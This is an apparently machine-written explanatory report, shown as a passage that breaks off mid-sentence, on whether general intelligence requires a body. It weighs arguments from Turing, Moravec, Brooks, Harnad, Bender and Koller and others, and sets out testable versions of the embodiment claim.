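# Does General Intelligence Need a Body? Judging and Testing Whether Language and Vision-Language Models Are Enough

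## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and the philosophy of mind have argued about whether general intelligence requires a body for about as long as electronic computers have existed. AI systems that learned mostly from text now prove theorems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, yet no household robot has the general competence of a ten-year-old child. Some researchers attribute the gap to a shortage of good robots and robot data, which they expect engineers to fix in time. Others think these systems lack something that only sensing and acting can teach, and that this will limit their reasoning as well as their performance on physical tasks.

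The claim about robots needs some care, because humanoid robots are now very good at some athletic tasks. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. But The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (October 2026), by Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University, notes that no robot system can yet reliably sort, wash, hang, fold and iron a basket of clothes. Laundry is harder because a T-shirt changes shape as soon as a gripper lifts one corner, while a running track stays the same. Tau Robotics rents humanoid cleaning robots to San Francisco households for $30 an hour, but remote technicians in VR goggles supervise them and step in when they get stuck, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (August 2026). The company's chief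 executive said that the robot does not know how to walk upstairs and that people mostly direct where it vacuums.

### How the models learn

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the one that did come next, its penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. An optimisation procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. If a passage reads "She let go of the glass and it fell", a network that gave "fell" most of the probability gets a smaller penalty than one that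 spread the probability over many words. Training therefore favours weights that reflect how glasses behave, at least as far as people have written about it.

Developers then train the network further with rewards. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and that network's score serves as the reward. In another, a program checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. Both methods make the network being trained more likely to produce the kinds of answers that scored well.

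In the simplest arrangement, the weights then stay fixed while people use the model. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop on neuroscience and AI, counts only two time scales in a language model: long, expensive training and fast use that doesn't change the weights. Animals, by contrast, adapt over seconds, hours and years. The report acknowledges that models trained only on text seem to have an internal model of the world and of people, though it notes that not everyone agrees.

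A vision-language model also takes in images or video. In a typical design, software cuts the picture into small square patches and a vision network turns each patch into a list of numbers. Words also enter the model as lists of numbers, so the patches can go in the same sequence, and the model can predict the next text from the words and patches before it. It is trained largely on captioned pictures and web pages that mix images and prose. This data is passive, meaning that someone else chose where to point the camera and nothing the model did could change what it received next.

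A software agent is a model that acts through code, files and websites. The model writes a command in an agreed format, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input as text or a screenshot. An agent repairing a program might run the tests, read the error message, edit a line and run the tests again. Results like these are active data, since they depend on the learner's own choices, and developers can train on them by rewarding the runs that end well. A model can therefore learn by acting without having a body, so even if intelligence requires action, it doesn't follow that it requires a body.

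### From Turing's two routes to Brooks's robots

Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. Turing ended the paper by hoping that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields" and asking where to start. One option was a very abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English roughly as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

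It is tempting to read this as a choice between mind and body, but Turing's second route mentions sense organs and no limbs. Earlier in the same discussion, Turing had suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, and had noted that it would have no legs to go and fill the coal scuttle with, and perhaps no eyes. This did not seem a serious worry. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. (Keller still had touch and movement, so the example says more about eyes and ears than about bodies.)

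Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward alone. If a teacher uses only rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of signals sent, so the teacher also needs an "unemotional" channel. Language models do not exactly fit either of Turing's routes, since they began with language and skipped both chess and sense organs. But their training is consistent with his point, because they get most of their information from text and are shaped by reward afterwards.

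For some decades the abstract route gave quicker results. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, illustrates it with two tasks. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people on the cats until the 2010s.

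Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the brain have evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, so evolution has had little time to refine it and engineers should find it easier to copy. Moravec also thought, though people often overlook this, that human reasoning works only because the older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. If that is true of reasoning in general, a machine that reasons without such knowledge should eventually run into trouble. However, the fact that sensorimotor skills are harder to engineer does not establish that reasoning depends on them.

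The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and mostly ignore those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so difficulty is bound to look reversed between people and machines. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012. That seems a good reason not to assume that robots' present weakness is permanent, although the weakness is real.

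Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, responded to the same experience by starting with the body. Robots were usually designed to build a central model of their surroundings from sensor data, reason over that model, and then move. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) rejected this plan. Brooks's robots ran many independent processes in parallel, each connected directly to the world through perception and action. One process might keep the robot from hitting things while another kept it wandering, with no shared internal map. The robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices. A companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991), named embodiment and situatedness as the two cornerstones of the approach. Situatedness means roughly that the robot deals with the world in front of it rather than with a description.

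*Intelligence without Robots*, a published reply, agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. It argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them cost far less. Today's software agents work in such environments, so it is important to say what a body is.

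### What counts as a body

Fellous and colleagues define an embodied system as a physical, biological or simulated system that is autonomous and in feedback with its environment, taking in signals through sensors and changing its surroundings through actuators. Under their definition, the system also has an identity that persists through time and a body with a shape and physical limits, which can interact with the physics of its world and with other agents. A good system handles the delays between sensing and moving by predicting ahead. Unlike Brooks, the workshop's participants expect such a system to develop internal models of itself and its environment so that it can try out possible actions before taking them.

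Because the definition has several parts, a system can satisfy some and not others, and it helps to think of embodiment in degrees.

| System | Feedback with an environment | Body with physical limits | Physics it has to deal with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model answering questions | Only through the conversation | None | None |
| Software agent | Yes: commands go out, results come back | None | None |
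| Simulated body | Yes | Yes, in software | The simulator's approximation |
| Physical robot | Yes | Yes | The real thing |

Whether a software agent is embodied is disputed. It has the loop, and one could call its screenshots sensors and its commands actuators. But it doesn't meet the workshop's definition, because it has no shape and isn't subject to physical forces. It can also usually take its time deciding what to do with a file, whereas a robot has to react to a slipping glass before it falls. People will tend to call a software agent embodied if they think the loop is what matters, but not if they think weight, friction and delay are. In this report, embodiment means a physical or simulated body in a continuous loop with its environment, and bodily experience means training data that such a body produces by sensing and acting.

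Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Their main reason is that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that complex behaviour is evolutionarily continuous from octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to humans. This is weaker support than it may seem, because every agreed example also has a metabolism and an evolutionary past, and a feature that all known cases share may only reflect how intelligence happened to evolve. Their definition also counts a simulated body, so the hypothesis could be true even if no machine ever needed to touch a physical object.

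### Grounding

Grounding is the link between a symbol and the thing it stands for outside the symbol system. The term comes from *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990), which criticizes the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules. Such rules depend only on the shapes of the symbols. People can interpret the results as being about horses or the weather, but Harnad argues that this meaning is in their heads.

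Harnad imagines trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone, where each entry leads only to other entries and never to what anything means. Learning Chinese this way as a second language is perhaps just possible, because codebreakers manage something similar by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, and he added in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help.

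The proposed solution starts with the senses. A learner sees many horses and, with feedback about their names, picks out the features that reliably separate a horse from a mule or a donkey. This connects the word "horse" to something other than words. The learner does the same for "stripes". A learner who has never seen a zebra could then recognise one at first sight from the description "a horse with stripes". Only a basic stock of words needs direct grounding, and the rest get their grounding from descriptions built on those words.

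Harnad did not regard neural networks as symbol systems, and gave them the job of connecting names to sensory input. A language model is a neural network, so it is not a symbol system under his strict definition. But its only input is symbols, which puts it in much the same position as the reader of the dictionary. A vision-language model gets much of what Harnad's learner gets, because it receives images together with their names. It does not get movement. Harnad's example needs no limbs, but he says in another footnote that motor grounding will no doubt matter as much as sensory grounding.

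Strictly speaking, Harnad noted, the symbol grounding problem concerns theories of the human mind. If ungrounded symbols produced all the performance AI researchers wanted, there would be no reason to require that the symbols mean anything to the machine. But Harnad suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. Experiments can test that suspicion more readily than they can test whether symbols mean anything to a machine.

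### General intelligence

General intelligence commonly means the ability to learn and carry out the wide range of intellectual tasks that a person can, rather than skill at one of them, such as chess. The usual name for a machine that has it is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The scope of the idea is unclear, and this affects whether it requires a body. Turing's hope covered purely intellectual fields, whereas Fellous and colleagues are willing to describe intelligence more broadly, as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a complex and changing environment. An octopus easily fits that description while a theorem prover barely does, and the need for a body follows almost from the wording. Fellous and colleagues also suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be the key to the "actual"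 kind. No performance test could settle that distinction unless someone first said what the actual kind can do that the simulated kind cannot.

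## Stating the claim so that it could be false

People who say that intelligence needs a body may mean any of four things, and an experiment that refutes one may not be evidence against the other three.

### Four claims and what would refute them

The task claim is that physical tasks, such as washing a plate, need a body to carry them out. No observation could refute this, because a physical task is by definition one that some body has to perform. The body doesn't have to belong to the thinker. If a language model tells a person which valve to close and the person closes it, the person's body does the task. So the task claim is true, but it isn't about intelligence. It matters mainly because people often rely on it, without saying so, when they argue for the other claims.

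The control claim is that a model with no bodily experience cannot competently control a body when given one. To refute it, researchers could connect a model whose training included no data from any robot or other body to a robot, and compare it with a person who operates the same robot remotely after the same amount of practice. A person is a fair comparison because people can do many household jobs through a cheap remote-controlled arm after a few hours. The result will depend heavily on the control interface. A model that sets the motor torques has to deal with weight and friction itself. A model that tells a trained controller to "pick up the cup" relies on bodily experience that the controller's builders collected, so its success would refute only the claim that such a model cannot direct a robot that has already been trained to move.

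The learning claim is that some abilities that are not themselves physical cannot be learned without bodily experience. Most of the philosophical dispute is about this claim. It is hard to refute because it doesn't say which abilities, so a defender can name another whenever a model without a body masters one. Defenders therefore need to list the abilities in advance, such as judging from a written description whether a load will tip over, or working out what causes what in an unfamiliar system. The claim fails if a model with no bodily experience matches people on every listed ability, using problems that were not in its training data. Failure on one ability would not confirm the claim, since the model might only need more data. Better evidence would be an error rate that stops falling however much text, video and software experience developers add, but falls again once they add bodily experience.

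The cost claim is that a model can learn those abilities without a body, but can learn them much more cheaply with bodily experience. Let *N*(*s*) be the lowest cost of training a model to reach score *s* on one of the listed abilities with no bodily experience, and let *B*(*s*) be the lowest cost when developers may spend part of the budget on bodies. *B*(*s*) can never be larger than *N*(*s*), because developers may choose to spend nothing on bodies. The claim is that *N*(*s*)/*B*(*s*) is large, and its defenders should specify beforehand how large, perhaps ten. A ratio close to one would refute it. The costs have to include robots, repairs and operators' wages as well as computing, or the comparison will overstate the savings from bodily experience.

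In these terms, the learning claim is the extreme case in which *N*(*s*) is infinite and *B*(*s*) is finite. No experiment can distinguish an infinite *N*(*s*) from one that is merely too large for anyone to reach. But researchers can measure the ratio of *N*(*s*) to *B*(*s*) at several scores that are feasible to reach and see whether it keeps growing as the score rises.

### Definitions that settle the answer in advance

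Some definitions of general intelligence make all this measurement unnecessary. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, writes that a true AGI must be general across all domains, and that any complete definition must include problems that originate in physical reality, such as repairing a car or untying a knot. Only a body can untie a knot, so under this definition general intelligence requires a body.

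Spiegel also moves from the task claim to a stronger one without saying so. Two people can play the board game Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor, do the dishes or drive a car that way. Spiegel concludes that such tasks need a conception of the physical world beyond what humans can say about it. But pen and paper can't sweep a floor because sweeping requires physically moving dirt, which supports only the task claim. Spiegel may be right that a system that had only read about sweeping, or watched videos of it, could not direct a broom, but the Othello comparison doesn't show this.

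*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them. It also sorts them by whether the tasks include everything, everything humans can do, or only the important part of either. These two choices largely determine what a definition implies about bodies. All the definitions below except Spiegel's appear in that paper.

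| Definition of general intelligence | What it implies about a body |
|---|---|
| Solving problems in every domain, physical ones included (Spiegel, in The Gradient) | The system needs a body, or the use of one, by the task claim alone |
| "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind) | The system needs no body to perform the tasks; the learning claim stays open |
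| Outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" (OpenAI) | The answer depends on how much valuable work is physical |
| Efficiency at acquiring new skills, allowing for prior knowledge and experience (the AI researcher François Chollet) | A system that needs far more experience for the same skill is less intelligent, so the cost claim matters as much as the learning claim |

Even Hassabis's wording leaves some room for argument about what counts as "cognitive". Goldfeder and colleagues take the word to exclude physical tasks like locomotion, but the brain does much of the work of catching a ball.

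A short exchange on X in July 2026 shows what happens when people leave the definition unsettled. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and a co-author of Goldfeder and Wyder's paper, was replying to Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University. LeCun (2026) wrote that there are not "yet" any level-5 self-driving cars, which would drive anywhere without human help, or any that learn to drive in a few hours of practice as a teenager does. He also wrote that no domestic robot can do what a ten-year-old does on the first request, and that no robot is nearly as smart as a house cat. He ended by calling the G in AGI "nonsense."

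All of these comparisons concern physical tasks. Someone who adopts Hassabis's wording can accept them all and still think that general intelligence is close, because that wording does not cover driving or housework. For someone who defines general intelligence as Spiegel does, the same facts are a serious objection. More facts about robots will not settle the disagreement until both sides agree on whether driving and housework count.

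LeCun's last remark isn't really about bodies. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is specialised for the tasks that mattered to survival and only looks general to humans. They point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people. Hassabis had objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people, with finite time and memory, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They would drop the word "general" and measure how fast a system learns new tasks, which explains why LeCun brought up the teenager. This view also fits a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget that LeCun cited, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*: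 intelligence is "what you do when you don't know."

### The argument that grounding is enough

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) try to derive whether intelligence needs a body from a definition of intelligence. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world and borrow the idea of grounding from Harnad. On their account, an agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causality, and learns from experience. They chose these four properties by examining five established definitions of intelligence and arguing that an agent with all four would satisfy each one. They then ask whether each property needs a body.

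Motivation requires an agent to prefer some states of its environment to others. Symbols alone don't rank those states, so the values have to come from outside, through grounding. Some theorists tie motivation to an organism's struggle to stay alive, which would make a body necessary. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just one difficult, long-lasting goal, and that a complex enough goal in a complex enough digital environment could also produce motivation. They think prediction needs neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text well enough to pass the Turing test. Understanding causality does need interaction, because an agent has to act and see what changes, but the environment can be digital as long as its rules are consistent. Learning from experience requires telling good states from bad and moving towards the good ones, which programs have done in chess and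 Go without bodies. Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment.

Ma and Narayanan illustrate this with a language model that works on the internet, keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. A cooperative human transfers money for it and gets it past bot checks, but contributes no ideas. Asked to earn a certain sum by a deadline, the agent might sell code fixes and small programs, compare the returns and expand whatever paid best. Ma and Narayanan are right that relying on a human's body takes nothing away from the agent's planning.

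The definition is the weak part of the argument, because none of the four properties comes with a required level or breadth. A program that learns noughts and crosses by trial and error has a goal, predicts the results of its moves, discovers which moves lead to which positions and improves with practice. Read literally, the definition makes this program intelligent, and hardly anyone in this dispute thinks it needs a body. One of the five definitions Ma and Narayanan started from measures an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", but the four properties leave out that breadth. If it is restored, the argument needs another premise, that a system without a body can have all four properties together over as wide a range as a person does. Their examples don't establish this, because they come from separate systems that each do well in one area. Their thought experiment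 assumes it, since someone has "implemented optimally" the agent it describes. They acknowledge that different definitions could lead to different conclusions.

A second difficulty is that their argument removes physical intuition, the sense of how objects will fall, slide or break, from the test. They accept that it may need a body but say intelligence doesn't require physical intuition, because intelligence is mastery of one's environment and an agent whose environment contains no physical objects can do without it. By that standard a chess program is intelligent too, since it has mastered the only environment it has. For general intelligence in the usual sense, the relevant environment is the one people ask questions about, and it contains physical objects. An insurance assessor, for example, needs physical intuition to explain in writing why a warehouse shelf collapsed, although writing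 the report takes only a keyboard. Physical intuition is therefore one of the best candidates for an ability that is not itself a physical task but might require bodily experience.

In an appendix, Ma and Narayanan also argue that a system could learn physical intuition without a body, and they cite programs that learned about gravity from visual input alone. But they concede that learning this way is extremely inefficient and that a body "may be the only tractable way" to gain physical intuition. In the notation above, *N*(*s*) would be finite but perhaps impractically large. So they reject the learning claim in principle while coming close to accepting the cost claim. For a company deciding whether to build robots, it may not matter whether learning without a body is impossible or only impractical.

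### The case that a body is necessary

Fellous and colleagues hypothesize that embodiment is necessary but perhaps not sufficient, while Ma and Narayanan argue that it is not necessary. A system that became generally intelligent inside a physics simulator would be consistent with both positions, because the workshop counts simulated bodies and Ma and Narayanan's definition covers only physical ones (although they speak of "virtual embodiment" elsewhere in their paper). They still disagree about whether a system with no body of either kind could be generally intelligent.

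The workshop's other argument, besides the evolutionary one, is that an agent that explores its environment, changes it and is changed by it will gain the experience needed to understand that environment, along with rewards and punishments that mean something to the agent. Embodiment could therefore give neural networks "a natural path" to capturing how the environment works. This is a reason to expect bodily experience to help, perhaps a great deal, but it doesn't rule out other paths, so it supports the cost claim better than it supports necessity.

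Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that a system needs a body both to reach AGI and to convince people that it has done so. They begin with general-purpose robots, which have to understand the physical world and their own bodies. This argument, which they admit is perhaps their least interesting, combines the task claim with the control claim. One could object that moving limbs is robotics and that AGI covers only high-level planning and reasoning. They answer that one could exclude vision and language in the same way, and that early AI research showed how much such abstractions leave out. They add that even planning depends on the body, because a route is feasible only if the ceiling is high enough and the floor strong enough for it. But a planner can use facts about bodies without having one, as navigation software for lorries does when it looks up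 bridge heights to send tall vehicles around low bridges.

Their argument about language is more interesting. A sentence gives one interpretation of a scene and leaves out most of the rest. If someone asks whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, every explanation eventually rests on other people having eaten bananas of that colour without harm. Somebody's body has to be at the start of this chain, but it need not be the learner's. Someone with a lifelong banana allergy can still pick out a ripe one. This shows that knowledge of bananas came from bodies, which opponents of the learning claim can accept, since they think people have recorded enough of that knowledge in text and photographs for others to learn from.

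Tan and Jaiswal note that there is no agreed test for AGI, so recognizing it depends on expert opinion. They predict that most discerning researchers would not be fully convinced until a system had controlled a robot in live, uncontrolled conditions for a long time. A survey of researchers could check this prediction, which makes it more testable than much of the literature. Some researchers have been convinced by less. Goldfeder and colleagues cite publications from 2023 and 2026 in which researchers claim that AGI, or human-level intelligence, has already arrived. Tan and Jaiswal also call real-world performance a "truer" reflection of AGI because exams and common-sense questions had failed to convince people. That doesn't follow, because a robot demonstration might persuade more people by being harder to fake, and a system could have an ability for years before anyone found a persuasive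 way to show it.

Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) is more cautious. It lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, including embodiment, for which the evidence comes from humans. Linguists have argued that people build abstract concepts out of bodily ones, as when they speak of grasping an idea. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who could still reason logically but made poor decisions after losing the bodily signals that normally guide choice. Bakshi accepts this as evidence about human thought but judges that it does not establish the strong claim, that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence. Bakshi instead argues that embodied grounding provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot.

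The moderate position is still a learning claim, because it is worded with "cannot". But it covers only training on language, so it implies nothing about a model that also learns from video or by acting through software. Bakshi also argues that a biological body is neither sufficient nor necessary for grounding, since a system might connect its symbols to the world through other kinds of sensors. On this view, much of what people hope to get from a body might be available without one.

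Bakshi states what would count against the framework, which is rare in this literature. One prediction is that no single advance in model design will bring proportional gains on robot and reasoning benchmarks within one generation of models. A single release would disconfirm it if, with the same weights and no task-specific training, the gains on the two kinds of benchmark were within a factor of two of each other. Bakshi's examples are RLBench and Habitat, which use simulated robots, and MATH and LogiQA, which test written reasoning. But the prediction doesn't test whether reasoning needs a body. It would still hold if a model's reasoning rose to expert level while its robot scores barely moved, and that result would further weaken the learning claim.

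In *Position*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl make a weaker claim, that embodied AI is the next fundamental step towards AGI. This is advice about what to research next, and it could be good advice even if there are other routes to AGI.

### Whether a software agent already has a body

Ma and Narayanan's internet agent has no body by their definition, but it might count as embodied under Tan and Jaiswal's if one reads "sensorimotor" generously. Tan and Jaiswal count sensorimotor engagement with "a physical or virtual environment" that mirrors a human's experience of the world. They note, however, that people don't usually regard game-playing programs as embodied, even though each game has its own physics and walls that can't be walked through. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, gives a stricter definition. It requires a closed loop of perception, cognition and action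 in the physical world, subject to the agent's shape, the limits of its motors and the laws of physics, so no software agent meets it.

Running on a physical computer doesn't make a software agent embodied. Ma and Narayanan argue that the hardware is not part of the agent, because the same computation gives the same result on any hardware. This is correct but doesn't distinguish software agents from robots, because a robot's control program could also run on different hardware and the robot would still have a body. The difference is that the robot's program acts on physical objects, while the software agent acts on files.

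The most important step is to decide whether software agents count as embodied before seeing the results. If they mastered every ability on the learning claim's list, a defender could say that they had been embodied all along, because they acted and observed the consequences. That would save the sentence "intelligence needs a body" by changing its meaning to "intelligence needs interaction", which Ma and Narayanan already believe. To keep the learning claim falsifiable, its defenders have to accept in advance that software agents have no body. The need for interaction is then a separate hypothesis, and an experiment could test it by comparing a model trained only on passive data with one that had also learned by acting through software.

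### Who is betting on what

OpenAI and Anthropic have put most of their effort into language models and, more recently, software agents. *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI*, a 2022 essay, already described their path as bypassing robotics. In effect they are betting against the learning claim, at least for the abilities they expect to sell. This doesn't commit them to a position on the control claim, since they could believe that a capable enough model will learn to run robots later, or they could leave robots to other companies.

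LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds world models, networks that predict how a situation will develop so that a system can plan by trying out actions in advance. Dina (2026) reported in July, in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, that he considers language models a dead end. Fortune (2026) reported that he said at Davos in January that training on text only would never reach human-level intelligence and that "We need the real world." Fortune also reported that the company hopes to develop its models from video, which is passive data if other people recorded it. People often take LeCun's position as support for embodiment, but if AMI reached human-level intelligence that way, its success would count against the learning claim as much as a language model's would. Tan and Jaiswal noted in 2023 that LeCun's work on world models barely mentioned embodiment as a requirement.

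China's government named embodied AI among the industries of the future in its work report of March 2025, and the Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan listed it again as a source of economic growth. The task claim is enough reason for a government to want robots in factories and care homes, so the policy is little evidence of whether Chinese officials think reasoning depends on a body. But it will probably fund much of the robot data that researchers would need to test whether it does.

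## What the main arguments predict

People who think intelligence needs a body usually give one of four reasons: words get their meaning from the world, only intervention reveals causes, the senses deliver far more data than text, and evolution produced perception and movement long before language. Each reason implies that models without bodies will fail at something specific. This section identifies those predicted failures, because several of the arguments support a weaker claim than the one people use them to defend.

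### Meaning

The best-known argument about meaning comes from the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They separate the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding *e* means working out *i*. A model that learns only by predicting text gets many expressions but no intentions, so they conclude that it cannot learn which intentions go with which expressions, however much text it is trained on.

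In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it becomes good at predicting how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's experiences with it, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it falls back on "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar exchanges. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus has no idea what A means.

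The argument therefore predicts a failure that users could observe. Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They thought more text would not help, because people keep finding new things to say about a changing world and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. When they asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the bear question, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

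Later models did better. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observed in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. These models had read about levers, siege engines and coconuts, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people chatting. But Bender and Koller can't use that difference to defend their argument, since they held that the quantity of text was irrelevant. They could say instead that the reader supplies the meaning, as A does on receiving the octopus's compliment. That explains how vague praise can pass for understanding, but not how A could build a working catapult by following instructions, since interpreting them generously wouldn't make the catapult work.

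Text can be this informative because relations among words reflect relations among things. Suppose the octopus learned from the messages how far apart each pair of twenty villages was, but not where any of them was. It could draw a map with every village correctly placed relative to the others, although the whole map might be shifted, turned or flipped over. If it then learned where three villages that weren't in a straight line were, it could locate the other seventeen. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who showed GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a few colour words with their numerical codes. It then gave good codes for colour words that weren't among the examples.

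Benjamin Spiegel suspects that such successes involve less understanding than they seem to. He writes in The Gradient that a model could reject "The fridge is in the apple" without knowing anything about sizes if it had learned a special rule of grammar that lets apples be in fridges but not fridges in apples. A model could learn such rules from enough text, but 10,000 nouns form almost 100 million ordered pairs, most of which never appear in print. A model that stored a rough size for each noun would need only 10,000 numbers to answer for every pair. Questions about pairs that nobody has written about, such as whether a cello fits in a kettle, should therefore help show which kind of knowledge a model has.

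Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly ask a more philosophical question, whether anything inside a language model is about the world at all. The model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and if each vector gets its significance only from other vectors, the model is in the position of Harnad's dictionary reader. They call this the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five things people mean by grounding and argue that only referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents, matters here. Linking the word "football" to stored sensations of kicking isn't enough, because it connects two internal states without explaining how either comes to be about footballs.

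One argument is that language models can meet two conditions for referential grounding, which come from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things. First, an internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, learning or evolution must have selected the state because it carries that information. Models can meet the first condition because people who perceived the world wrote the text they learn from, so the text carries information about what those people perceived. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they learned of it from others. Further training can meet the second condition when developers reward accurate answers, since the internal states that remain are then partly those that track the facts.

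Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, replied that indirect grounding works only for a learner that already has a basic stock of about 1,000 directly grounded words. Harnad insisted that the learner has to ground these itself, by recognising and handling the things they refer to, and that a system with only words could never do so. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a language model merely borrows its connection to the world from the people who rate its answers, and adds that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of language. If so, this kind of grounding makes no difference to what a model writes, and someone who only wants to know what models will be able to write can leave the question open.

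Even if Bender and Koller are right, their argument does not show that a learner needs a body. It concerns systems that learn only by predicting text. They accept that a learner could acquire meaning from text together with photographs, and that program code gives partial grounding if it comes with tests listing expected outputs and the learner's developers have equipped it to interpret them. Vision-language models and software agents already learn from these kinds of data. The argument would support the need for a body if it added Harnad's requirement that the learner must handle things. But Harnad's own example learner recognises a zebra from the words "horse" and "stripes" without having handled one.

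Bodily experience might still make learning more efficient. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people sense and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of such a recording. Like a language model, this network never touches anything, but its data contain far more about how the world responds to human action. They regard this as a difference of degree, which fits the claim that a body makes learning more efficient. In a 2026 summary of their paper, they add that putting a language model in a robot gives the model no new connection to the world if a separate subsystem controls the robot's movements. They think vision-language-action models, which map camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements, are different because their training selects internal states that help actions succeed.

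### Causation

Two mechanisms can produce identical records but respond differently when someone interferes with them. Suppose a device has a lamp and a fan, and every minute someone records whether the lamp is on (*X* = 1) or off (*X* = 0) and whether the fan is on (*Y* = 1) or off (*Y* = 0). In model A, a hidden electronic coin *Z* controls both. In model B, the coin controls only the lamp, and the lamp's circuit switches on the fan.

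| | Model A: hidden common cause | Model B: direct cause |
|---|---|---|
| How the values arise | *Z* is a fair coin, *X* = *Z*, *Y* = *Z* | *X* is a fair coin, *Y* = *X* |
| What the records contain | Half (0, 0) and half (1, 1) | Half (0, 0) and half (1, 1) |
| P(*Y* = 1 given *X* = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that *Y* = 1 after someone sets *X* to 1 by hand | 0.5 | 1 |

In model A, turning the lamp on by hand disconnects it from the coin, but the fan still follows the coin and runs half the time. In model B, the fan runs whenever the lamp is on, whoever turned it on. We can't tell from the records which model is right, because each possible record has the same probability under both. Someone who starts out thinking the models equally likely will still think so after any number of entries. A few trials by hand can distinguish the models. If the fan stays off even once while somebody holds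 the lamp on, model B is false. If it runs every time, the odds in favor of B double with each trial and reach 1,024 to 1 after ten.

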